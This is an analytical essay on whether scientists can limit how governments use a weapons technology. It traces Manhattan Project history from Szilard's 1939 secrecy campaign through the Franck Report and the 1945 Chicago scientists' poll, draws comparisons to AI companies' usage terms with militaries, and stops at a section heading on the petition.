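# Whether scientists who develop a dangerous technology can still limit its use once governments and militaries have it

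## What would it mean for scientists to limit the use of what they built?

Scientists who develop a technology with military value have often tried to keep some say over what governments do with it. Physicists tried with the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Chemists, biologists and cryptographers later faced similar problems, as did private companies selling artificial intelligence (AI) to armed forces in the 2020s. At least some of the time, these people wanted a limit on use, which is a restriction on what anyone may do with a technology that already exists. A rule that an army must warn a city before bombing it is a limit on use. Rules that nobody may build the bomb, or that no second country may have one, are different kinds of restriction.

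Much of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. It grew out of a small committee that President Franklin Roosevelt set up in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to him that a bomb of enormous power was conceivable. The US Army Corps of Engineers took over during 1942. It created the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August and, according to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*, put Army engineer Leslie Groves in charge of the project on 17 September. Physicists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, opened in spring 1943 to design the bombs. Its staff exploded the first one in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on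 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), puts the spending at about $2.2 billion. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts it at $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945. Ord gives the workforce as a little over 125,000 people at the peak and around 500,000 over the whole period, of whom perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 were scientists.

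Four of those scientists matter most for the question of use. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré physicist, conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped Einstein draft the letter to Roosevelt. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist, urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill in 1944 to bring the Soviet Union into an agreement before anyone used the weapon. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist from Berkeley, directed Los Alamos. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, chaired the Chicago committee that called in June 1945 for a demonstration of the bomb in an uninhabited place.

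### Four aims

When people talk about scientists "controlling" a technology, they can mean any of four aims. Szilard pursued three of them within six years.

Szilard did not try to stop the invention. He pressed the American government to start work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would get there first. He did try to slow the spread of the knowledge, by persuading colleagues not to publish results that German physicists might read. By 1945 the United States was going to have the bomb, and he wanted to limit what the President might do with it. That was the subject of the petition, in which he also tried to shape the policy around the weapon by asking the President to weigh the danger of an arms race. Bohr's proposal was also about policy. He was less concerned with a particular target than with whom to tell, what to agree and how to keep the peace afterwards.

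People easily confuse slowing a technology's spread with limiting its use, because the same treaties often serve both. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts two successes of nuclear governance: only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, although dozens could have, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. These achievements are separate. In August 1945, the only country that had the weapon used it twice in four days. Since then, more countries have acquired it, but none has used it in war. The number of nuclear states therefore gives very little information about whether anyone has limited use, and a long period without use is no evidence that spread has stopped.

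The aims can also conflict. Szilard proposed secrecy to limit the spread of knowledge, but once the government adopted it wholesale, Groves and his superiors could make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics, which Gosling describes as an advantage. Newspapers, voters and most members of Congress could not object to a use they had never heard of. Secrecy may have kept knowledge from Germany, but it also prevented worried physicists from appealing to the people they would normally have turned to.

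The differences between stopping a technology, slowing it and limiting its use matter even more when it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Few people want to stop a dual-use technology altogether, and spreading its civilian uses may be official policy. The Atoms for Peace initiative of 1953 set out to share nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Vermeer thinks that it probably accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons but also produced much of the system that later limited them. The same AI models can write software and sort intelligence reports, so stopping or slowing them would restrict civilian uses along with military ones, and the argument is mostly about how they are used.

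### Means of control

An aim doesn't help developers unless they have some influence over the people who decide. A means of control is anything that gives developers that influence. The wartime examples below come from Ord and Gosling, and the treaty example comes from Vermeer.

| Means of control | What the developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding work or knowledge | Refuse to take part, or keep results to themselves | In 1940 the physicist Louis Turner, at Szilard's request, held back a paper on the route to plutonium |
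| Ownership | Hold the legal rights to the invention, or own the firm that makes it | Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 |
| Contract terms | Sell only on stated conditions | An AI company writes its usage policy, its rules on what customers may do with its models, into a sale |
| Technical access | Keep hold of something the user needs in order to run the technology | An AI company that runs a model on its own computers cuts off a customer |
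| Advice | Put their views to officials from the inside | Oppenheimer and three other physicists advised the committee that considered the bomb's use in 1945 |
| Public campaigning | Appeal over the heads of officials | Veterans of the project used the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn the public about nuclear war |
| Law or treaty | Persuade governments to bind themselves and others | The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted nuclear testing |

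The first two examples were about the technology's spread. Szilard wanted to keep his patent secret, which required assigning it to the British government, so he gave it to the Admiralty in 1936. Ord concludes that the patent had almost no strategic effect, because intellectual property law had no force once the great powers were at war and the technology was this important. This suggests that ownership in general is an unreliable way to restrain a state, since the state itself enforces claims such as patents and company shares.

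Contract terms and technical access played little part in governing the bomb's use in the 1940s, because the physicists were not selling anything and the government owned the plants. For an AI company, they are the obvious places to start. A military customer may respond by insisting on "all lawful uses", a contract term that lets it use the model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon over terms of this kind. A company can control technical access only while it alone holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Vermeer finds that things without physical form are generally far harder to govern than physical things, and that the regimes that have worked concentrated on physical objects. Weights are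 stored as a file, which is harder for an inspector to find than a uranium plant.

### Transfer and proof

The effectiveness of any of these means changes at two points. Transfer is the point at which a government or military can use the technology without its developers' consent. Proof is the demonstration that the technology works. With the atomic bomb, transfer came before proof, although one might expect scientists to demonstrate an invention before the military takes it over.

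In the first half of 1942 the work still belonged to a civilian body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development under the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush himself negotiated the project's handover to the Army Corps of Engineers, which received process development, materials purchasing, engineering design and site selection, along with $54 million, about 60 per cent of the proposed budget for 1943. The scientists' section kept university research and pilot plants, with about $30 million. Gosling describes the result as a change from a project dominated by research scientists to one in which they had a supporting role. All this happened before anyone had produced a chain reaction. On 1 December, the day before the Chicago pile first ran, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium works. The Trinity test came two years and ten months after Groves's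 appointment.

By 1942, scientists no longer controlled the decision to use the atomic bomb. After that, no official needed their consent to any plan, though they could still slow the work down. One could fairly argue that, on a strict reading, the transfer came only with finished bombs in the summer of 1945, because until then the Army had authority over a weapon that did not exist and could not be built without the physicists, who might in principle have gone home.

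Proof also came on more than one date. The chain reaction proved the physics, and the Trinity test proved the plutonium bomb, whose design relied on a difficult inward explosion. The uranium bomb was simpler, and its designers were confident enough to skip a test. It was proved only when it was used, because Little Boy, the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, was the first of its type to be exploded.

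An AI company can meet the two moments in the opposite order, releasing a model to millions of civilian customers and showing what it does before it has any military customer. By the time a defence ministry approaches it, the company has a working product that it still owns. But a military that can see the product works also knows exactly what it wants to buy, so the company may not be in a stronger position than the physicists of 1942 were.

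### Employee, adviser, owner

Which means a scientist can reach for depends a good deal on the position he or she occupies.

Employees who object to how their work will be used can refuse to do it, resign or try to organise colleagues, but only if they know what the work is for. The historian Alexandra Levy, in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, says that officials deliberately kept the project's purpose from most of the people involved. She puts the number of people involved at more than 600,000, somewhat above Ord's figure. Scientists at Los Alamos knew more, because Oppenheimer had insisted on a free exchange of ideas within the laboratory.

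Scientists who officially advise a government learn more, and sooner, than those outside it, but officials choose who advises them and on what. In October 1941 Roosevelt reserved atomic policy for the Vice President, the Secretary of War, the Army Chief of Staff, and two science administrators, Bush and James Conant of Harvard. Ord recounts that Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy, whereas British scientists had been giving advice on the bomb's use. Ord thinks Bush's instruction was a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about the bomb's consequences came from the scientists he had told to keep quiet. A year later Bush secured his office one of the three seats on the Military Policy Committee, alongside the Army and the Navy, hoping to give scientists better access to decisions. Four physicists, including Oppenheimer, became formal advisers on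 the use of the bomb only in 1945.

None of the bomb's scientists really held the third position, owner or head of a company. Szilard came closest with his patent, but he gave it away. The firms on the project were in a similar position. Groves had to court DuPont by appealing to its managers' patriotism, and they resisted before they agreed. A company of that size could withhold a whole engineering organisation, while a physicist could withhold only his own work. But DuPont had not invented the technology and did not own it. The head of an AI company may control the product, employ the people who made it and sign the contract with the military. Researchers at the same company have leverage over their employer, and over the government only through that employer.

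These positions can overlap. Oppenheimer ran a laboratory for the Army and advised on the use of the bomb it built, which gave him a hearing that Szilard never had and a stake in the project's success.

### Telling influence from coincidence

To credit scientists with limiting a use, we need to know what they asked for, what the government did, and whether the government would probably have done it anyway. The last is the hardest to establish. Ord concedes that nobody can know for sure what would have happened if particular individuals had acted differently, but he points out that five great powers tried to build the bomb during the war, so one country's choices can serve as a rough check on another's. Where no such comparison exists, the best evidence is usually what officials were planning before the scientists spoke up.

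Limits on use can also come from civilian officials. In late May 1945, according to Gosling, a committee of scientists and Army Air Force officers named Kyoto as one of the four best targets for the atomic bomb, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, removed the city from the list because of its cultural importance to Japan.

Physicists did stop the plan to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory. Groves wanted it and Oppenheimer had accepted his reasons, but the physicists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected to serving as commissioned officers. The main holdouts were Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, both then at the radar laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Groves and Conant responded with a letter promising that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. Bacher joined on the understanding that he would resign the moment the Army militarised the laboratory,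 which it never did. Both the earlier plan and the physicists' request are on record, and without the objection Los Alamos would very probably have opened under military command. The physicists had real bargaining power in early 1943, but the concession they won concerned their working conditions and put no restriction on what the Army might do with the bomb.

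## Could scientists have kept the atomic bomb from being built?

When physicists bargained with Groves over the terms of the bomb project in 1943, it already had money, sites and an Army officer in charge. To prevent the bomb altogether, scientists would have had to act earlier, while only a few people knew the ideas behind it. At first only Szilard knew them. In London he had imagined a chain reaction in which a neutron (a particle without electric charge) hits an atomic nucleus and frees two more neutrons, which hit two more nuclei, and so on, releasing enormous energy.

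### Szilard's patent

Szilard tried to have his 1934 patent kept secret by warning British officials that the idea might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office turned down his offer of the patent on 8 October 1935, and the Admiralty accepted it only in February 1936.

Historians differ over what Szilard wanted from the patent. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) treats it as Szilard's attempt to control how his work was used, by the only means then open to a scientist. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans and used it to bring the idea to military officials who might pay for research. They didn't pay, and Szilard may have been lucky, since Physics World's *Leo Szilard*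 reports that he was later glad not to have begun the search in Britain, where his work might have helped Germany get a bomb first.

Szilard's patent gave him no control later, partly because states at war disregard patents, but also because he had already given the rights away and they did not cover much. Wellerstein examines the patent on his blog, Restricted Data, and finds that it does not describe a bomb, or really a reactor either. When Szilard wrote it, nobody had discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, and he did not know which element would sustain his reaction. One of his examples passes neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium and relies on a bound pair of neutrons that nobody had observed. By December 1938 he had given up on it and written to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, but he cancelled the withdrawal a few weeks later when he heard about fission.

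### The secrecy campaign of 1939

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered uranium fission in December 1938 and published at once. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* quotes a letter in which Szilard wrote that the discovery might lead "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs". That depended on whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others and sustain a chain reaction. Other physicists could see this too. Ord notes that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another.

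Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep the answer to themselves. He took this to Fermi, an Italian refugee and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, whose response was "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi, who put the chance of a chain reaction at about one in ten, thought that meant they should play down the possibility, while Szilard thought they should assume it would work.

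Szilard also worried about Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris. He wrote there on 2 February 1939, promising to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris too, but did not mention secrecy. The French received no cable, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy on principle, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers back. When he learned of the French article, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot-Curie would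 have to stop publishing too, since otherwise they would see his results without sharing their own.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what and when, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

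By 7 April Joliot-Curie had refused to join the secrecy pact. Weart gives several reasons. The French group believed in open science, expected industrial power long before any bomb, and needed to be first in order to raise money for work on power. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia, and a garbled American news release made it look as if the secret was already out. Weart suggests that they might have found a letter from Fermi or Bohr more plausible.

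On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the Ministry of Education and two other scientists wrote to the War Office, and by the end of the month the Germans had held a secret meeting and started a project.

Weart is probably too generous in thinking that the campaign came "within an inch of success". Two groups had detected the neutrons within weeks of each other, American journalists were already writing about explosive chain reactions, and German chemists had discovered fission. French silence would have gained some months, possibly useful ones, but it could hardly have kept the idea from Germany for the length of a war.

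### What the later silences achieved

When war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to impose secrecy, and in April 1940 an admiral who sat in on a meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

The first result the physicists withheld was about graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which is carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured neutron absorption in carbon and found that it was very low. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, who ran the department, made the same request, and Fermi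 gave in.

Later that year German physicists made their own measurement, got it wrong and abandoned graphite. From then on they depended on heavy water, mostly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart concludes that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord questions this because Soviet physicists also measured graphite correctly and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed.

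A paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, would have been harder to miss than a Soviet one. But a correct measurement of graphite's neutron absorption might not have been enough for the Germans to build a reactor with it. The Soviets had the correct figure and still set graphite aside, because they considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator. In July 1939 Szilard thought of the arrangement that works best, a lattice of uranium lumps spaced through the moderator. The Germans worked mostly with layers and first tried a lattice in February 1945. So Fermi's silence may have kept them from an approach they would have struggled with anyway. It also left the British, who had made the same mistake about graphite, unaware of it until the Americans told them.

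In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper proposing that uranium-238, which makes up over 99 per cent of natural uranium, could turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. Turner thought this could be a way to get energy from uranium-238. Szilard realized that chemists could separate the new element, later named plutonium, from the uranium, which is far easier than separating two kinds of uranium. He persuaded Turner to delay publishing the paper by implying that an official secrecy scheme was under way, though none was yet.

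The delay gained very little against Germany, because German physicists worked out the same theory in July 1940. Turner's silence may have mattered more with the Soviets, who did not understand the theory until spies told them in 1943. But two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, had published the first step towards plutonium in June 1940 without seeing its connection to fission, and the Soviets overlooked that paper for three years. They might have overlooked Turner's paper too, although it stated the conclusion explicitly.

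The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped settle the argument in favor of secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send papers on fission to his committee first. Within weeks, and without government involvement, the committee controlled all American publication of fission research.

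The physicists' self-imposed secrecy was the most successful attempt by scientists to withhold their work, but they did not keep control of it. Wellerstein told Grace that between 1939 and 1943 control passed gradually from individual physicists to their journals, then to civilian agencies and finally to the Army. The physicists who began the secrecy expected it to be temporary. It also hid less than they hoped, because the Soviets noticed that well-known names had vanished from the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

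### Why the same people asked for a bomb

Szilard and his friends wanted secrecy mainly to keep the bomb from Germany. If they could not rely on secrecy, the next best thing was to have the bomb before Germany did, so the people who argued hardest for secrecy were often the ones who went to governments.

In July 1939 Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, set out only to warn Belgium against selling Germany uranium from the Congo. An acquaintance with White House connections persuaded Szilard to approach Roosevelt. In a letter to the president dated 2 August, Einstein warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt appointed the uranium committee, which promised $6,000 for materials and then did almost nothing for months.

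Early in 1940 Szilard tried to use the threat of publication to make the government work faster. He wrote a paper on how to build a graphite reactor, sent it to the *Physical Review* with a request to delay printing, and arranged for Einstein to tell the White House that it would appear unless the government wanted it stopped. As Szilard recalled the plan, he would withhold the paper only if officials also agreed to take some action. The government's uranium committee met again in April, so he got at least a hearing, but he had not asked for any limit on how the technology would be used.

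Accounts differ on how much the 1939 Einstein–Szilard letter to Roosevelt mattered. Ord credits Szilard with the largest part in getting the American government involved. Wellerstein doubts that the letter much changed when the bomb was built. The government spent about $15 million on the project in the three years after the letter and $1.8 billion in the three years after that, which supports his view. He puts the turning point in 1941, when a British report reached Americans who could act on it.

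That report grew out of a secret memorandum that two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote for the British government in 1940. Earlier estimates had made a bomb look impractically heavy. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin had calculated that a bare sphere of uranium would need to weigh 44 tons. Frisch and Peierls instead considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare kind that splits easily, and estimated that a pound or two would be enough. Their figure was too low, but it suggested that an aircraft could carry a bomb. They argued that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon and that the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of another. Britain should therefore start production quickly, even if it did not intend to attack with the bomb. Deterrence was thus part of the case for building the bomb from the outset, but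 Frisch and Peierls did not make their help conditional on its being used only as a deterrent.

Frisch later explained that he had spoken up because Britain was at war, the idea was "reasonably obvious", and some German scientists had very probably had it too. The last two beliefs were reasonable, but they seem to have been wrong. American physicists did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British told them about it, and the evidence Ord cites suggests that the Germans never did. Only the Soviets definitely reached the idea on their own.

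If Wellerstein is right about the British report, the United States could well have had no bomb by August 1945 had Frisch and Peierls kept silent. This is speculation, and somebody would have made the calculation eventually. But it suggests that scientists could have delayed the bomb past the end of the war, though not prevented it. It also suggests that the two men best placed to delay it had strong reasons to think their silence would leave Hitler with the only bomb.

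### The German programme

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Germany had an official project by spring 1939, with more political commitment behind it in the early years than the American effort had. In April 1942 its physicists showed that an experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Germany also had the industrial means, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. But it was short of physicists, because half of the German nuclear physicists whose work had been cited before 1933 emigrated. Several of them went on to work for the Allies.

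After the April 1942 result, the German physicists could have argued for a huge expansion, but they did not. Some people later claimed that they had held back on purpose, to keep the bomb from Hitler. That would be the most important case of withholding on record, but the claim depends on private motives, for which recollections after a lost war are poor evidence. The error over graphite, the shortage of heavy water, an accident that wrecked a reactor, a government with other priorities and doubts that a bomb was worth the effort explain most of what happened. Wellerstein says that American scientists had also concluded by about 1941 that a bomb was probably too difficult to justify the effort, and nobody suspects them of sabotage. The Germans also did not behave much like people hiding something. They published their own discovery of neptunium in 1942 and were still improving their reactor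 a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. By late 1944 there was good evidence that it had failed, and Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but the programme continued.

### Could scientists have set a condition in 1941?

Roosevelt decided to keep atomic policy within a small group when Bush finally brought him the British findings in October 1941. Ord, following the historian Richard Rhodes, adds that Bush's diaries show he particularly wanted to quiet Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, two of the most senior physicists involved, when he told the scientists to leave policy alone.

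In one respect, the scientists were in their strongest position before any reactor worked and before the Army arrived, because money could not replace the people who understood the problem. All research came to only about 8 per cent of the project's eventual cost, but Ord thinks it would have been very difficult for any country to find many more scientists of that quality during the war. Because they were so scarce, physicists who were prepared to stay away from Los Alamos could win a promise that the laboratory would stay civilian.

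In 1941 the scientists were not prepared to stop the bomb from being built. They believed that threatening to withhold their work over the terms of use would give Germany time, and officials knew this too. Lawrence had been pressing Washington to go faster. Szilard and Fermi were not US citizens, and in June 1940 the chairman of the uranium committee had dissolved an advisory group they sat on, partly because of this. Ord describes the scientists' various schemes to shape events but lists none from 1941 that asked for a limit on use.

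The scientists could probably have obtained a right to be heard. The British already allowed it, and Ord suggests that Roosevelt could have commissioned written advice while making clear that he need not follow it. The physicists would then have had nearly four years to make the arguments that Szilard was still trying to put before a president in July 1945. They were less likely to have obtained a binding condition, which only Roosevelt could have granted, in secret, for a weapon that might never work. He died in April 1945, three months before the Trinity test, and a private promise would not have bound Harry Truman.

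## Why did scientists fail to change how the bomb was used in 1945?

Bohr made the first serious attempt in 1944. He argued in writing for making the Soviets partners before anyone used the bomb, and arranged for the document to reach Roosevelt. He hoped this partnership would prevent an arms race. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to persuade Churchill, and that Churchill rejected the idea out of hand.

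It is doubtful that Roosevelt supported Bohr's proposal. In September 1944 he and Churchill agreed on a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, which historians generally read as a rejection of it. At the end of that month Bush and Conant wrote to Stimson about the limits of secrecy, the danger of an arms race and the need for international inspection. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified documents, reports that two historians think they wrote because Roosevelt had a "cavalier" belief that Britain and America could keep the bomb to themselves after the war. If Roosevelt believed this, he had little reason to take Stalin into partnership. Bohr may have mistaken a friendly hearing for agreement.

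### What officials had planned by early June

When Truman took office in April 1945, preparations for using the bomb were well advanced. In February the high command had chosen the Pacific island of Tinian as the base for the bombers. On 25 April Stimson and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing. Groves wrote in his paper for the meeting that the first uranium bomb should be ready about 1 August and that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have absorbed the paper's 23 pages in a meeting that lasted at most 45 minutes. Truman complained during the meeting that he didn't like to read papers.

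Stimson brought a shorter paper of his own. He warned that the bomb might destroy modern civilisation and that the United States could not expect to remain its only owner, and he argued that creating it gave the country a moral responsibility. Scientists in Chicago spent the next three months trying to put similar arguments before Truman, who had already heard them from the official in charge of the Army.

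In the spring of 1945, Szilard tried to reach Truman through James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Byrnes refused to pass on Szilard's memorandum. As Szilard remembered the conversation, Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

Byrnes also represented Truman on the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian body that advised on atomic policy. Stimson chaired it, and it first met on 9 May. Its eight members included Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton. Four more scientists formed its Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl's brother Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History suggests that officials created the Panel partly to calm discontented scientists. That may be right, but its two examples of discontent, the Franck Report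 and Szilard's petition, both came after the Panel was formed.

On 31 May the Interim Committee agreed that the best target would be an important war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. The historian Barton Bernstein calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the houses would contain women and children. By 1 June the committee had concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to *The Interim Committee Report*, on 6 June Stimson briefed Truman on these conclusions.

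### The Franck Report

Arthur Compton wanted his staff to have a part in the decision. *The Franck Report and Its Critics* dates the "flurry of activity" in Chicago to 2 June, when Compton briefed them on the Interim Committee's findings. James Franck's committee, which included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, finished its reply on 11 June, formally titled the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945). Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it.

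The committee thought secrecy could not last. Within ten years other countries might have bombs that weighed less than a ton and could each destroy more than ten square miles of a city. The United States would then be unusually exposed, because so much of its population and industry lay in a few metropolitan areas. It could scatter its cities and factories, or seek an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. An agreement would require other governments to trust American promises. The committee thought they would find that hard if the United States had prepared an indiscriminate weapon in secret and then used it without warning. So it recommended first showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island.

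The committee thought a demonstration would improve the chance of a later agreement, but did not claim it would prevent an arms race. It expected the race to begin in earnest by the morning after the United States first revealed the weapon, whether through a demonstration or an attack.

If officials thought an agreement unlikely, much of the report's reasoning supported revealing nothing at all. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, reproduces a passage in which the committee estimated that the Americans needed another five or six years to build a really substantial stockpile, and would gain by delaying the arms race until then. In that case, the committee wrote, the country's leaders should weigh even a demonstration carefully and not leave the matter to "military tacticians alone".

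The case for a demonstration therefore depended on hopes of an agreement with Moscow. But Stimson and Truman, whom it was meant to persuade, agreed on 6 June that any nuclear partnership would require Soviet concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. The historian Martin Sherwin points out that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack on Japan to shock the Soviets. The committee thought the shock would ruin the chances of cooperation, while the advisers hoped it would improve them.

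Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, and Franck left it with one of the Secretary's assistants. In a covering note, Arthur Compton urged Stimson to study the report but said it ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He also said it overlooked the possibility that, if the bomb was not used in the war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would be like.

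Compton's second objection started from the committee's own concern, the peace after the war, but reached the opposite conclusion. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, made a similar argument in early July. But most of the atomic scientists thought that using the bomb would set a precedent for using it again. Ord supposes that both effects are real and doesn't know which is stronger, which seems fair because nobody in June 1945 had any evidence on the question.

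Rabinowitch later remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall", but the scientists' arguments got further than he knew. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, but Burr's collection includes a memorandum of 26 June in which George Harrison, Stimson's assistant on atomic matters, summarised the report's basic arguments for him. Stimson very probably knew what the Chicago scientists wanted, and why, six weeks before Hiroshima.

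The public first saw the Franck Report in May 1946, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a version that Army censors had cut. Wellerstein finds that many of the cuts had no technical justification. The censors inked and typed over one sentence that appears to say that early, unannounced use of the bomb might lead other nations to see America as "a nascent Germany".

### The Scientific Panel's answer

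The Interim Committee had asked its Panel of four physicists whether a harmless demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Ord recounts that they considered many of their own and other people's schemes and reluctantly decided that none would work. In their report of 16 June, reproduced in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, they first asked for a use that would improve international relations, then acknowledged an obligation to help save American lives. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

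The Panel and many of the Chicago scientists did agree on one recommendation, that the United States should tell its main allies, including the Soviet Union, about the bomb before using it. On 21 June the Interim Committee advised Truman to inform Stalin at the coming conference of Allied leaders, and Truman's diary from Potsdam records his decision to do so. This is hard to count as a success for the scientists, because on 31 May, before either group reported, the committee had already discussed whether to inform the Soviets. Telling Stalin that a weapon existed was also much less than the partnership Bohr had in mind.

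At the same meeting, the committee reaffirmed its advice to use the bomb as soon as possible on an urban and industrial target. It also recommended cancelling a clause of the wartime Quebec agreement that barred Britain and the United States from using the bomb against a third country without each other's consent. Even before anyone had tested a bomb, American officials wanted to remove a real limit on its use that the two governments had set.

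One member of the committee, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, changed his mind and on 27 June proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning, to preserve America's position as a "great humanitarian nation". Harrison forwarded Bard's memorandum to Stimson the next day, but it had no more effect than Franck's report.

### The Chicago poll

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory under him, to find out what the staff thought. According to *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), Daniels gave extracts from Compton's letter to eight section chiefs, who showed the questions to some of their people one at a time, and each voter put a number in an envelope. He counted 150 ballots. About 250 scientists worked under Daniels, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008).

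| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at the least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
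| 4. Make no military use of the weapon, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the least clear, because Daniels's memorandum does not explain the phrase. One voter might have imagined an explosion over an isolated base, and another a single bomb on a city with a war plant, followed by a pause. The ballots are consistent with either reading. On the second, Hiroshima was itself the demonstration, and 92 voters, or 61 per cent, chose options compatible with bombing it. If a demonstration had to spare cities, 127 voters, or 85 per cent, wanted something other than what happened.

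The wording of the question didn't help. *If They'd Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe*, from Foreign Policy In Focus, reprints a version that refers to "any new weapons that may develop" and does not mention atomic bombs or cities.

Later writers have sometimes oversimplified the result. Only 11 per cent of the scientists chose a demonstration with no military use, but the article *On July 4, 1945* claims that over 80 per cent favoured a demonstration and nothing more. Options 2, 3 and 4 add up to 83 per cent, but two of them provide for "full use" if Japan refuses to surrender. Adding those two to the option of immediate use shows that 87 per cent accepted full use either at once or eventually.

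The date of the vote is also uncertain. Daniels's memorandum, as published, dates it to Thursday 18 July, but that day was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the Trinity test of 16 July, which would fit Thursday the 12th. On either date, the voters could have known for at most a few days that the plutonium bomb worked.

### The petition and where it stopped

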